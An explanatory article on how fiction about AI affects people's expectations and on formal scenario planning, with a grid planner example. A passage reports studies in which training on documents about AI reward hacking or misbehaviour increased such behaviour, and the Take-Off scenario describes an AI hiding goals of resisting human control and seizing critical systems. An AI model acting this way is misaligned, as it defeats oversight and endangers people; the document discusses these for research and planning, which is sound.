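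It is easy to see which stories were useful only afterwards. If about ten of a thousand stories contain the feature that will matter to a planner, she can't tell in advance which ten, and picking one at random gives her about a 1% chance of choosing well. Once the feature has arrived, people talk about those ten and forget the rest. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Will the future be like 2001, or will it be like A.I.?* thinks reputations work the same way, and mentions Jules Verne, remembered for the time it takes to reach the Moon, and Arthur C. Clarke, remembered for geostationary satellites. Clarke is a poor example, since he proposed the satellites in a technical magazine rather than in fiction.

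Following authors who have been right before may not help her, because they may have been lucky. If a thousand authors each make ten independent guesses, each with a 1% chance of being right, about four authors will get two or more right by luck alone. Those four will seem to have foresight, but their next guess will still have only a 1% chance of being right.

Some people think the genre has predicted the future better than chance. The economic historian Robert Fogel, quoted in Econlib (2006), recalled the economist Simon Kuznets advising anyone looking for accurate old forecasts to skip the economists. In 1850, and again at the end of the century, economists had written that such fast progress could not possibly continue. Kuznets said that science fiction writers came closest. If he was right, they were right about the general direction, in that they expected much more to change. That is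 a reason to distrust experts who say a technology is about to stop improving, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two stories that both assume it will keep improving.

The planner can't prepare for every plot, but her general precautions don't depend on which author is right. Staff who can run the grid by hand would be as useful if an AI acted like Leinster's logics or Skynet as if it failed like the machine people worship in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops".

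## What stories about AI do to people's expectations

Bostrom supposed that films make some futures feel more realistic than they are, and Yudkowsky thought people treat invented events as precedents. Neither tested these ideas on an audience, but before either wrote about them, a psychologist had tested something similar using the 1976 American presidential election.

### Imagining that Carter wins

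In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates, shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the last championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

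Carroll also had some students explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference. He concluded that imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely, because people judge likelihood partly by how easily an event comes to mind.

Later experiments mostly support his idea, though they test variations of it instead of repeating his procedure. People who imagined being arrested or winning a contest came to think that event was more likely to happen to them, and homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when a company offered it. Repetition also matters. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students each invent 90 events that might happen to them within five years, using people, places and objects they knew. On the day of the test, the students imagined some events once and others four times, then rated each event's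 plausibility from 1 to 5.

| Kind of event | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The change for neutral events was small enough to be due to chance. Unpleasant events seemed the least plausible at first, but after four rounds they seemed about as plausible as neutral ones. In a later brain-imaging study, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, people again rated events as more plausible when they had imagined them more often (2.93 against 2.60).

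Watching six frightening films about machines is similar, except that the films aren't about the viewer's own friends and kitchen, which may weaken the effect. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) found that people believe more in an imagined future event when it fits what they know of their own lives, and a nuclear war started by a computer doesn't fit what most people know of theirs.

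Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, first published in 1985, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) described an invented illness to students. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the first version made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while struggling to imagine the second made them think it less likely. If the same holds for AI, people may underestimate the chance of a future simply because nobody has given them a clear picture of it.

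There is more research on the related question of whether imagining a *past* event makes people believe it happened. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, found a statistically significant effect in 11 of 17 datasets, though only a minority of participants changed their ratings of whether the event had happened. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* found the effect again in a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study's plan before the researchers had results.

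### Getting lost in a story

A novel or film supplies the images that Carroll's students had to imagine for themselves, and it holds people's attention for hours. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, a study of how absorption in a story, or "transportation", affects readers' beliefs. Their main story was about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. In the first experiment, with 97 readers, those who said they were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

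Perhaps people who already feared psychiatric patients found the story more absorbing. To check, Green and Brock gave some readers in a later experiment instructions that made it harder to get absorbed, and those readers agreed less with the story's beliefs. A 2013 meta-analysis by Riva Tukachinsky and Robert Tokunaga found an average correlation of 0.32 between absorption and story-consistent beliefs and attitudes, so absorption accounts for about a tenth of the differences in those beliefs and attitudes between readers. However, *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* describes three samples who received the same narrative and showed different patterns of absorption and counterarguing.

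In experiments by Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues, participants picked up false facts from stories and then claimed to have known them all along. The finding has held up well in follow-ups from Marsh's own laboratory. In 2006 Marsh and Lisa Fazio warned readers that the stories contained errors, but the warning did not help. Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error helped somewhat. The novelist Max Harms made a similar mistake when he confidently told someone he wanted to impress that the Disney corporation doesn't own Disney World. He had read it in a science fiction novel years earlier and remembered it as a surprising fact.

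Neither line of research shows that watching a robot film makes people think a robot war is more likely. Readers have little reason to question a background detail such as who owns a theme park, but viewers of *The Terminator* know that its war is made up. They may be more likely to absorb the film's less obvious assumptions, such as that a dangerous AI would become self-aware at a particular moment, or would want to kill people.

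### Sixty students in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology or worked in IT. They held 30 interviews in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and 30 in 2024–25. They first asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good long-term future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student really expected. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

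Students found bad futures easy to imagine. They described burning cities, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do, and about a third of them used a film as shorthand. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. They hoped for better healthcare or for robots that would do the washing-up, and many of their utopias were the present day with more convenient appliances. The few science fiction works they cited for a good future included *Elysium*, a film in which the rich live in comfort on a space station and everyone else is stuck on a ruined Earth.

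The students' own expectations were much more sceptical. Most thought the films exaggerated, and several explained that film-makers need conflict to attract an audience. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, six thought it entirely unrealistic, and the rest thought it partly realistic. A typical student rejected the war with the machines but expected a milder version of the underlying problem, such as people depending too much on technology. Many thought the extreme scenarios were 100 or 200 years away.

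The grid planner ought to treat Skynet in roughly this way, but she would need some reason to think the milder version likely, while the students seem to have started from the film and toned it down. If a film shows machines killing everyone and a viewer discounts that threat by nine-tenths, her remaining belief still comes from the film. Psychologists call this anchoring when the starting point is a number. The interviews don't show whether it happened here, because the students may also have had good independent reasons to worry about dependence on technology.

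People who avoid the films know their plots anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. A few had become more positive about AI because they thought the films portrayed it unfairly. This reaction resembles Piper's worry that people dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film.

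By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or an image generator. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs. Some thought the new systems made the films look less far-fetched, and others thought they showed how exaggerated the films were.

Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between the vivid bad futures and the vague good ones an "imagination gap", and attribute it to a shortage of positive stories. The gap is clear in the interviews, but its cause is not. People might find disasters easier to describe even without films about AI, because a disaster can be a single event, while a good society involves thousands of arrangements. The questions also covered robots and looked 50 to 100 years ahead, which probably brought films to mind. Interviews with sixty students in one city can't settle the cause, and Vicsek and Pinter do not claim that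 their results represent the public. Their results do suggest that what people can picture can differ greatly from what they expect, so a researcher who measures only how readily people mention the Terminator will overestimate how many expect a future like that.

### Surveys

The best-known survey on stories about AI is now mostly of historical interest. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain about four hopes and four fears common in these stories. Of the people who described AI in their own words, 25% mentioned robots. Respondents then said which of the eight ideas they had come across in the media or in conversation, and how likely they thought each was to come true.

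| Idea | Had heard of it | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 12% |
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 5% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 16% |
| AI strengthens the military | 30% | 42% | 7% |
| People prefer AI to human company | 20% | 18% | 25% |
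| AI lets us live forever | 19% | 19% | 28% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 26% |
| AI makes us more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 30% |

The four ideas that most people had heard of were also the four that most people thought likely. This could be because hearing a story often makes it seem probable, because the media talked more about developments that really were likely, or because people remembered the ideas they already found believable. The wording also matters, since "AI might make our day-to-day lives easier" is a far more modest claim than "we could live forever", and Cave and colleagues point out that the ideas phrased as extremes scored lower.

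The third idea is the survey's version of an uprising, but its wording doesn't mention violence or rebellion, so the 30% who thought it likely could have been picturing a hostile AI like Skynet or a program that plays chess very well. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when describing AI, and two of them named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues say that this is too few to show whether fiction influences the public.

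Asking people directly whether films influenced them produces higher figures. In *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026), a survey of 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India, 67.5% said science fiction films were a primary influence on their views of AI. But people are poor judges of what influenced them. The seven students in Budapest who denied any influence and then cited films may have underestimated it, while some of those in Jammu may have overestimated it because a film is easier to remember than a hundred news items.

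Researchers can instead compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't, but the results are mixed. Young and Carpenter (2018) found that viewers had more reservations about robotics, while Brewer and colleagues linked science fiction to support for AI. Neither result would show how films affect attitudes, because people choose what they watch. Someone who loves gadgets may watch more science fiction and like AI for the same reason, while people already worried about machines may seek out films that reflect that worry. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of the research up to 2025, concludes that the effect on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context.

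### Experiments on reading about AI

To find out what effect a story has on people, researchers have to assign it at random. The largest recent experiments of this kind on AI used news headlines instead of fiction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits, and a control group read none.

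The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, a small but real shift after a minute or two of reading. The question asked how likely AI was to cause *or be capable of causing* the problem, so the ratings don't measure probability alone. Someone could reasonably think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe but unlikely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity and added separate questions about likelihood and impact in the later experiments.

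*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) also found that people's views shifted within one session when they read material explicitly about risks, but describing AI in humanlike terms made almost no immediate difference. If films work the same way, the Terminator's human face might matter less than critics of such portrayals suppose, and the claim that machines are dangerous might matter more. The comparison is only suggestive, because a few humanlike verbs in a text are a much weaker cue than a human actor on screen.

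*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments on something closer to a story. With an AI's help, people wrote a personal episode about how a policy risk might affect them, involving satellites in one experiment and science funding in the other. The risks felt closer to them than to people who read a vignette by an expert, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Their attitudes to the policies changed less consistently. One explanation in the paper is that views on science funding were more settled, because it had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years. Someone today who reads about AI every week may likewise be harder to sway with a film than someone in 1984 who had hardly thought about it.

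There is also direct evidence that stories can help people think of more possibilities. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared three groups of people listing harms that medical AI might do. One group had no story, one read a story, and one also discussed it interactively. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 kinds of harm and measured their variety with Shannon entropy,

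*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers that fall into category *i*. The more evenly people spread their answers over many categories, the higher *H* is. A value of *H* corresponds to 2^*H* equally common categories, which makes the results easier to read.

| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common harms |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 2.329 | 5.0 |
| Story only | 2.927 | 7.6 |
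| Story and discussion | 3.701 | 13.0 |

Without a story, 79% of the answers fell into three categories: worse health, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy. Only the group that discussed the story mentioned harms to culture or political life. The grid planner would want this broader coverage, but the measure counts likely and absurd harms equally, so we can't use it to judge whether anyone's expectations improved. Discussion added more variety than the story did alone, which suggests she would get more from watching a film with her engineers and arguing about it afterwards than from watching it by herself.

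### Does Skynet use up our worry?

Even a small increase in worry about AI from films could be harmful if people then worry less about something else. Agar and Vilaça (2025) make this argument about Skynet in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They borrow "charisma" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for people whom others treat as having exceptional powers. Conservationists know that the public cares about Siberian tigers and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Skynet is similarly more charismatic than climate change as an extinction threat.

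Agar and Vilaça's second premise comes from the psychologist Elke Weber, who says people have a "finite pool of worry". If the pool can't grow, extra worry about Skynet leaves less for other dangers. Agar and Vilaça distinguish good reasons for worrying more from bad ones. A scientific report that the climate is warming faster than expected is a good reason because it's evidence, while a film with attractive actors is a bad one. They accept that a hostile superintelligence is possible and that ChatGPT justifies a bit more worry than before, but they conjecture that some of the recent increase in worry came from the films.

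Agar and Vilaça offer no measurements for this, and they don't estimate how much worry AI deserves, so they can't rule out that the films push people towards the right level. They allow that this can happen. A referee reminded them of *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which an ice age arrives almost overnight. Climate scientists don't take that plot seriously, but Agar and Vilaça agree that the film made the climate crisis more charismatic.

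Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the idea of a fixed pool of concern, at least within the subject of AI. Reading about extinction did not reliably reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people consistently rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines seemed to lower the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, a borderline significant result. In the third, which had more participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. These published results don't cover climate change, which is Agar and Vilaça's example, and a few headlines are a weak test of the effect of forty years of Terminator films.

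Institutions may be less able than individuals to attend to both extinction and more immediate harms from AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the headline experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and what regulators attend to. A parliamentary committee or a grid planner has limited working time, however many risks they can worry about. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction largely unsupported in politics. California's governor, for instance, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content during the debate about extinction. This shows that legislators can address both, though they might have passed more such bills without that debate.

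### Harms's case for fiction

Max Harms thinks fiction has done a lot of good by getting people to take dangers seriously. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*, which he published the day his own novel about China and advanced AI came out, begins with Ronald Reagan watching *WarGames* in the summer of 1983. In the film, a teenage hacker gets into a military computer and nearly starts a world war. Reagan ordered a national security review, which reported that the problem was "much worse than you think", and the first federal rules against malicious hacking followed. Joe Biden reportedly became more concerned about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film. The physicist Leo Szilard had read about "atomic bombs" in an H. G. Wells novel, and remembered it in 1933 when Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harvesting nuclear power.

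Harms gives more personal examples from AI safety. Several people in the field have told him that his novel *Crystal Society* made them aware of the risks. One reader commented that it helped him grasp some important ideas and led him to Bostrom's work. Several AI researchers, including Neel Nanda and Alex Turner, have said that Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) was central to their decision to work on existential risk. At a 2014 reunion of rationality workshop alumni, some attendees tried to find questions that would split the group in half. The first one that did was "Are you here because of HPMOR?"

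These are good examples of fiction changing lives, but they come from people whose lives it changed. Readers who finished the Harry Potter novel and went into unrelated careers were not at the reunion. Harms acknowledges that for everyone who chose a career because of a story there will be several who didn't, and that his love of *Dune* and his interest in transhumanism may both come from an inborn disposition. He also doubts whether Yudkowsky's novel did more for the movement than Yudkowsky's essays did.

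Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about the wider public. They argue that campaigns focused on extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Harms could reply that a few dozen researchers and one president can matter more than a large audience.

Harms's explanation of why fiction works should worry anyone who cares about calibration. He says a thriller holds people's attention for 300 pages, makes them less defensive than an argument would, and lets its author set inconvenient facts aside. He also says that well-written fiction exploits the conjunction fallacy, the mistake most students made about Linda. Yudkowsky complained that stories mislead people in this way. Harms accepts that nearly all of these advantages work equally well for falsehoods, so he asks authors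 to write stories that leave readers better at predicting the real world.

Harms therefore agrees with Agar and Vilaça on most of the psychology. All three think a story can make people care about a danger without giving them evidence for it. They disagree mainly about whether people would worry too little or too much about AI without such stories. Experiments on audiences can't settle this, because the answer depends on how dangerous AI is.

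Reagan's case is the most reassuring of Harms's examples because, after seeing the film, he asked people who knew the real systems whether such a break-in was possible rather than treating the plot as a forecast. Their answer gave him a reason to act that didn't depend on the film. If they had said it was impossible, he could have dropped the matter after taking up some officials' time. Researchers who read a novel and then went on to Bostrom's arguments did something similar, but they were checking the novel against more arguments, while Reagan's officials could inspect actual computers.

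### When the audience is a language model

Stories about AI may also affect AI systems, because developers train language models on huge collections of text that include such stories. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude cheats on its tasks but didn't show how to cheat. Models trained on documents that said Claude cheats did so more often, and further training removed the worst of the behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often on tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened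 these effects but didn't remove them. Both experiments used large numbers of documents written for the purpose, and neither separated fiction from other writing, so nobody yet knows how much ordinary novels and film scripts affect models.

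## How formal scenario planning builds a set of futures

Formal scenario planning starts with a decision a group has to make. The group lists what could affect that decision, then derives several contrasting futures in which to test it, none of which has to be exciting. When Reagan asked his officials about *WarGames*, he worked in the opposite order, starting with a future taken from the film.

### From RAND to Shell

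In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might start and what might follow, since there had never been one to study. He called these accounts scenarios, a word Hollywood used for the outline of a film. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that government agencies in the United States and France began using scenarios in the same decade for policies whose effects would last for decades.

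The oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up scenario planning in the late 1960s, and Pierre Wack became its best-known planner. He and his colleagues had considered a future in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices rose sharply. When prices did jump in 1973, Shell coped well enough for other companies to notice. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, said they used scenarios. One famous success is weak evidence that the method works, because nobody collects the scenarios that didn't help. A later study linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but as Phadnis and colleagues point out, strong companies may simply be more likely to use it.

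### A grid contract in four futures

The most familiar technique sets two uncertainties against each other in a grid to produce four scenarios. Peter Schwartz, who also worked at Shell, popularised it in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). A planner could complete the grid in seven steps.

1. *Fix the decision and the horizon.* A supplier has offered to run her grid with its AI system for ten years, and she has to answer by spring. Her horizon is therefore 2036.
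2. *List the driving forces*, meaning outside developments that could change how the decision turns out. Hers include demand from data centres, the law on liability for blackouts, the skill of attackers, the pace of AI research and the number of companies with strong systems.
3. *Separate the near-certain from the uncertain.* The law already requires her region's last coal plant to close in 2031, so the closure goes into every scenario. She also treats it as near-certain that AI will be at least as capable in 2036 as it is now.
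4. *Choose two uncertainties* that matter a great deal to the decision. She picks how far AI systems take over the research that produces better AI, and how many companies or governments hold the strongest systems.
5. *Derive four scenarios* by combining the two extremes of one uncertainty with the two extremes of the other.
6. *Test the decision* in each scenario.
7. *Name early signs* that would show which scenario is on its way.

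Automated research matters to her because each generation of AI could help build the next one faster. The number of holders affects what she pays, whether she can change suppliers, and what her attackers use.

The two uncertainties should also be fairly independent, or some of the four combinations will hardly ever happen. These two may be linked, since the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures for policymakers, suggests that very capable AI would probably take so much data and computing power that few organisations could build it. The planner keeps all four combinations anyway, because automated research might discover cheaper methods that spread quickly.

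| | One or two actors hold the strongest systems | Many actors hold them |
|---|---|---|
| People still do most AI research | *Big Supplier*: AI improves slowly, and two companies set the price | *Price War*: dozens of similar systems compete, and prices fall every year |
| AI does nearly all AI research | *Closed Doors*: systems change faster than she can test them, and their owner or its government can cut her off | *Open Season*: her attackers have systems as strong as hers, and new attacks appear every week |

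She then compares three answers to the supplier. Under option A, she signs a ten-year contract and disbands the staff who can run the grid by hand. Under option B, she refuses and keeps AI out of the control room. Under option C, she lets the software run the grid on two-year contracts and has the staff keep practicing manual control.

| | A: sign for ten years | B: refuse | C: short contracts and drills |
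|---|---|---|---|
| Big Supplier | Works well | Costs more than the neighbours' grids | Works, with some wasted drills |
| Price War | Overpays for years | Costs more still | Changes to cheaper suppliers |
| Closed Doors | Nobody can run the grid after a cut-off | Carries on as before | Falls back on the staff |
| Open Season | Depends on one supplier's defences | People respond too slowly to attacks | Changes to better defenders |

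Phadnis and colleagues call a choice *robust* if it is useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none, and *contingent* if it is useful in some and wasteful in others. Option C looks robust and A is clearly contingent. However, the table leaves out what C costs, which makes C look better than it should. The planner also based every entry on her own judgement of four invented worlds, so the table adds no new information about the real one.

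She wants early signs that she can look up. One is the gap between the best closed AI models and the best open-weight ones, which anybody can download and run. The Government Office for Science puts the gap at around three months now and about 18 months in one of its concentrated futures. If it grew from three months to nine, she would take Big Supplier and Closed Doors more seriously. She could also watch how much of their research AI developers say they have handed over to AI, though they have reasons to exaggerate.

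Published AI scenarios use the same design. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs by 2030* (2026) derives four futures for employment from the pace of AI progress and the readiness of the workforce.

The planner's table has a serious gap. She got the idea of control software that resists a shutdown from the film, but none of her four scenarios includes it, because neither of her uncertainties is about whether AI does what its operators intend. She could add such software to Closed Doors as an extra detail, but nothing in the procedure would prompt her to. With only two uncertainties, every other driver either stays fixed or gets whatever value the writer happens to give it.

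### 243 combinations

Morphological analysis allows more drivers. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s to go through all the possible solutions to a problem. A group lists every driver, gives each one a few possible states, and considers every combination. It then throws out the combinations that contradict themselves.

Suppose the planner uses five drivers with three states each.

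| Driver | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research done by AI | Little | About half | Nearly all |
| Holders of the strongest systems | One | A few | Many |
| Access to those systems | Owners keep them private | Owners sell their use | Anyone can download them |
| Behaviour | Does what operators intend | Sometimes doesn't | Hides what it is doing |
| Role on power grids | Advice | Routine control | Full control |

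There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, too many to discuss one at a time, so she can check pairs of states instead. Five drivers make 10 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of states, which gives her 90 to check. With ten drivers, there would be 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of states.

Of the 90 pairs, "one holder" with "anyone can download them" is contradictory, because everyone who downloads a system holds it. Excluding this pair removes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, since each of the other three drivers can take any of its three states. "A few holders" with "anyone can download them" is contradictory for the same reason, and excluding it removes another 27. No combination has both one holder and a few holders, so the two exclusions don't overlap, and 189 combinations remain.

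Those two exclusions are safe because they rest on logic, but others rest on what the group believes about the world. For example, an operator might give full control of a grid to software that hides what it is doing, because she may not know that it is hiding anything. Somebody in the group will probably say that no operator would do this, and excluding the pair would remove 21 more combinations, including everything that resembles Skynet. A pair can look implausible just because nobody has yet thought of how it could come about, and the method then removes every combination that contains it.

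Checking pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three states are combined. If a company could afford any two of drills, spare transformers and a second supplier, but not all three, every pair would pass even though the full combination was impossible. After the checking, someone still has to choose a handful of scenarios from the combinations that remain, which number well over a hundred.

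### The British government's five futures

In 2023, the Government Office for Science used this method to build a set of AI scenarios. With the help of more than 70 experts, it identified five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that were both very important and very uncertain. Each had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Testing each outcome against every other reduced these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

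The office published an updated set in June 2026. It kept the old uncertainties with small changes, but after comments from reviewers it separated job losses from the adoption of AI, bringing the total to six. It rewrote all the scenarios and added one on entirely new themes, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with opportunities. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
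|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

High distribution means that many companies and countries have systems close to the best available. In Slow Burn, progress slows after a market correction in 2028, and many organisations don't trust AI with much. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but cheap downloadable systems spread everywhere and criminals use them too. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms and people still supervise most of the work. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most of the world and British unemployment reaches recession levels.

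Take-Off covers much of what the grid planner took from *The Terminator*. During training, the leading AI system develops goals that include resisting human control. It hides them well, and its operators dismiss the warnings because they are racing a rival country. By 2030 the AI controls critical systems. The scenario has no hero and no date on which the machines attack. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned against staying too close to Hollywood, is one of the outside experts the office thanks for advice or review.

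These scenarios are more useful to planners than most films because they cover power bills, tax revenue and hiring as well as catastrophe, and planners can see which assumptions produced each scenario. They also leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can add a policy and consider what it would change.

The score table makes gaps easy to find. Only Take-Off has capability above 3, and it has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation. So the set contains no future in which AI far exceeds people and stays under control, and none in which many actors hold such systems, as in the planner's Open Season. The office acknowledges another gap. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be used more widely, but law, cost or public distrust could keep very capable systems out of most workplaces.

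Even the lowest capability score stands for systems substantially better than those of 2026, so none of the scenarios shows a real standstill. Two other sets do include one. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four paths for the OECD, from stalled to accelerated progress. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios, from a new "AI winter", a period when progress and funding dry up, to an intelligence explosion. Reading several sets helps less if the same people worked on them, just as reading many stories helps less if they copy the same few originals. Hobbs, for example, is also listed among the British office's outside experts.

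The way these groups choose their scenarios slightly reintroduces the problem Bostrom complained about. The Centre for Future Generations says it wanted futures that were thought-provoking and diverse as well as plausible, and the British experts voted for diverse and informative ones. Experts voting on that basis would be unlikely to pick a future in which everything turns out middling, however probable it was.

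### Other ways to explore AI's future

Avin compares nine kinds of tool for exploring AI futures, including fiction, expert surveys, reviews of evidence, trend lines, workshops and role-play exercises in which people play companies and governments. He places scenario planning alongside participatory workshops, which he describes as a more open version of an originally corporate process. At the time, he knew of no such workshops on the long-term future of AI. The British workshops partly fill that gap, although they concentrate on 2030.

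Of the tools he compares, fiction is the only one he calls "overly abundant", and he credits it with unbridled imagination but not with realism. Trend lines rest on measurements that people can largely agree on, but they are hard to extend when progress may speed up or jump. Surveys record what experts believe but not why. Groups of experts from different disciplines can cover more of a complicated subject than one discipline could, but they risk groupthink and conservatism. Scenario workshops also risk conservatism, because a group that has to agree on what is plausible will most easily agree on what its members already think.

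Avin also says that novelists have little accountability as guides to the future, because readers and critics judge their books on other grounds. Scenario planners are somewhat more accountable, because clients need to use their results and reviewers can object to them. But a set of scenarios without probabilities can hardly be proved wrong, so it can't be checked against what happens the way a weather forecast can. Avin concludes that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, though several can widen the range of futures that people consider.

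### What scenarios do to people's confidence

Scenario planning is supposed to correct overconfidence. Suppose a manager says she is 90% sure that next year's profit margin will be between 6% and 8%. If she were well calibrated, the true figure would fall inside her 90% ranges nine times out of ten. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so most people would do better with wider ones.

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker tested whether working with scenarios widens the ranges people put around their forecasts. MBA students chose their own strategic questions, such as a company's market share, and gave a forecast and a range for each. Their ranges were wider after they worked with scenarios. The experiment had no control group, so some students might have widened their ranges merely because they were thinking about the question again.

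He explains the benefit as one bias counteracting another. People are too sure of the future they expect, and they also find detailed stories more probable than they should, which violates the conjunction rule. Several detailed stories about other futures therefore make them less sure of the one they expected. This could work, but the two errors cancel only if they are about the same size, and the method has no step for measuring either.

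The technique can also backfire. A note in Schoemaker's *Scenario Planning*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article for managers, reports that asking people why an extreme outcome might happen can narrow their ranges. They come up with reasons, find them hard to believe, and become surer that the outcome won't happen. Sherman and Cialdini's students reacted similarly when they struggled to imagine an illness with vague symptoms.

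Other experiments have contradicted Schoemaker's results. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek had psychology undergraduates forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Those who had used scenarios were more confident than a control group.

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, in which shippers, carriers and government planners assessed real projects, such as highways and ports, over a 30-year horizon. At one workshop, the experts changed 69.5% of their judgements after seeing several scenarios, but their average confidence hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814. At another, they changed 55.1% of their judgements, again with no clear shift in confidence. The scenarios therefore did not correct any overconfidence the experts had at the start.

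More worryingly, the experts in the morning sessions seem to have leaned towards whichever future they were given, as the grid planner did after seeing one film. Each expert worked with only one scenario, which the researchers had assigned at random within each type of organisation. The experts then said whether the agency should make each investment at all, not whether it would pay off in that scenario. When they changed their minds about a project that suited their scenario, 62.9% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47.2% for all projects. When the project was a waste in their scenario, 68.6% of the changes were against it, compared with 52.8% for all projects. Some of this may be real learning, since a discussion can reveal a use for a port that nobody had considered, but a scenario assigned at random is no evidence that its future is coming.

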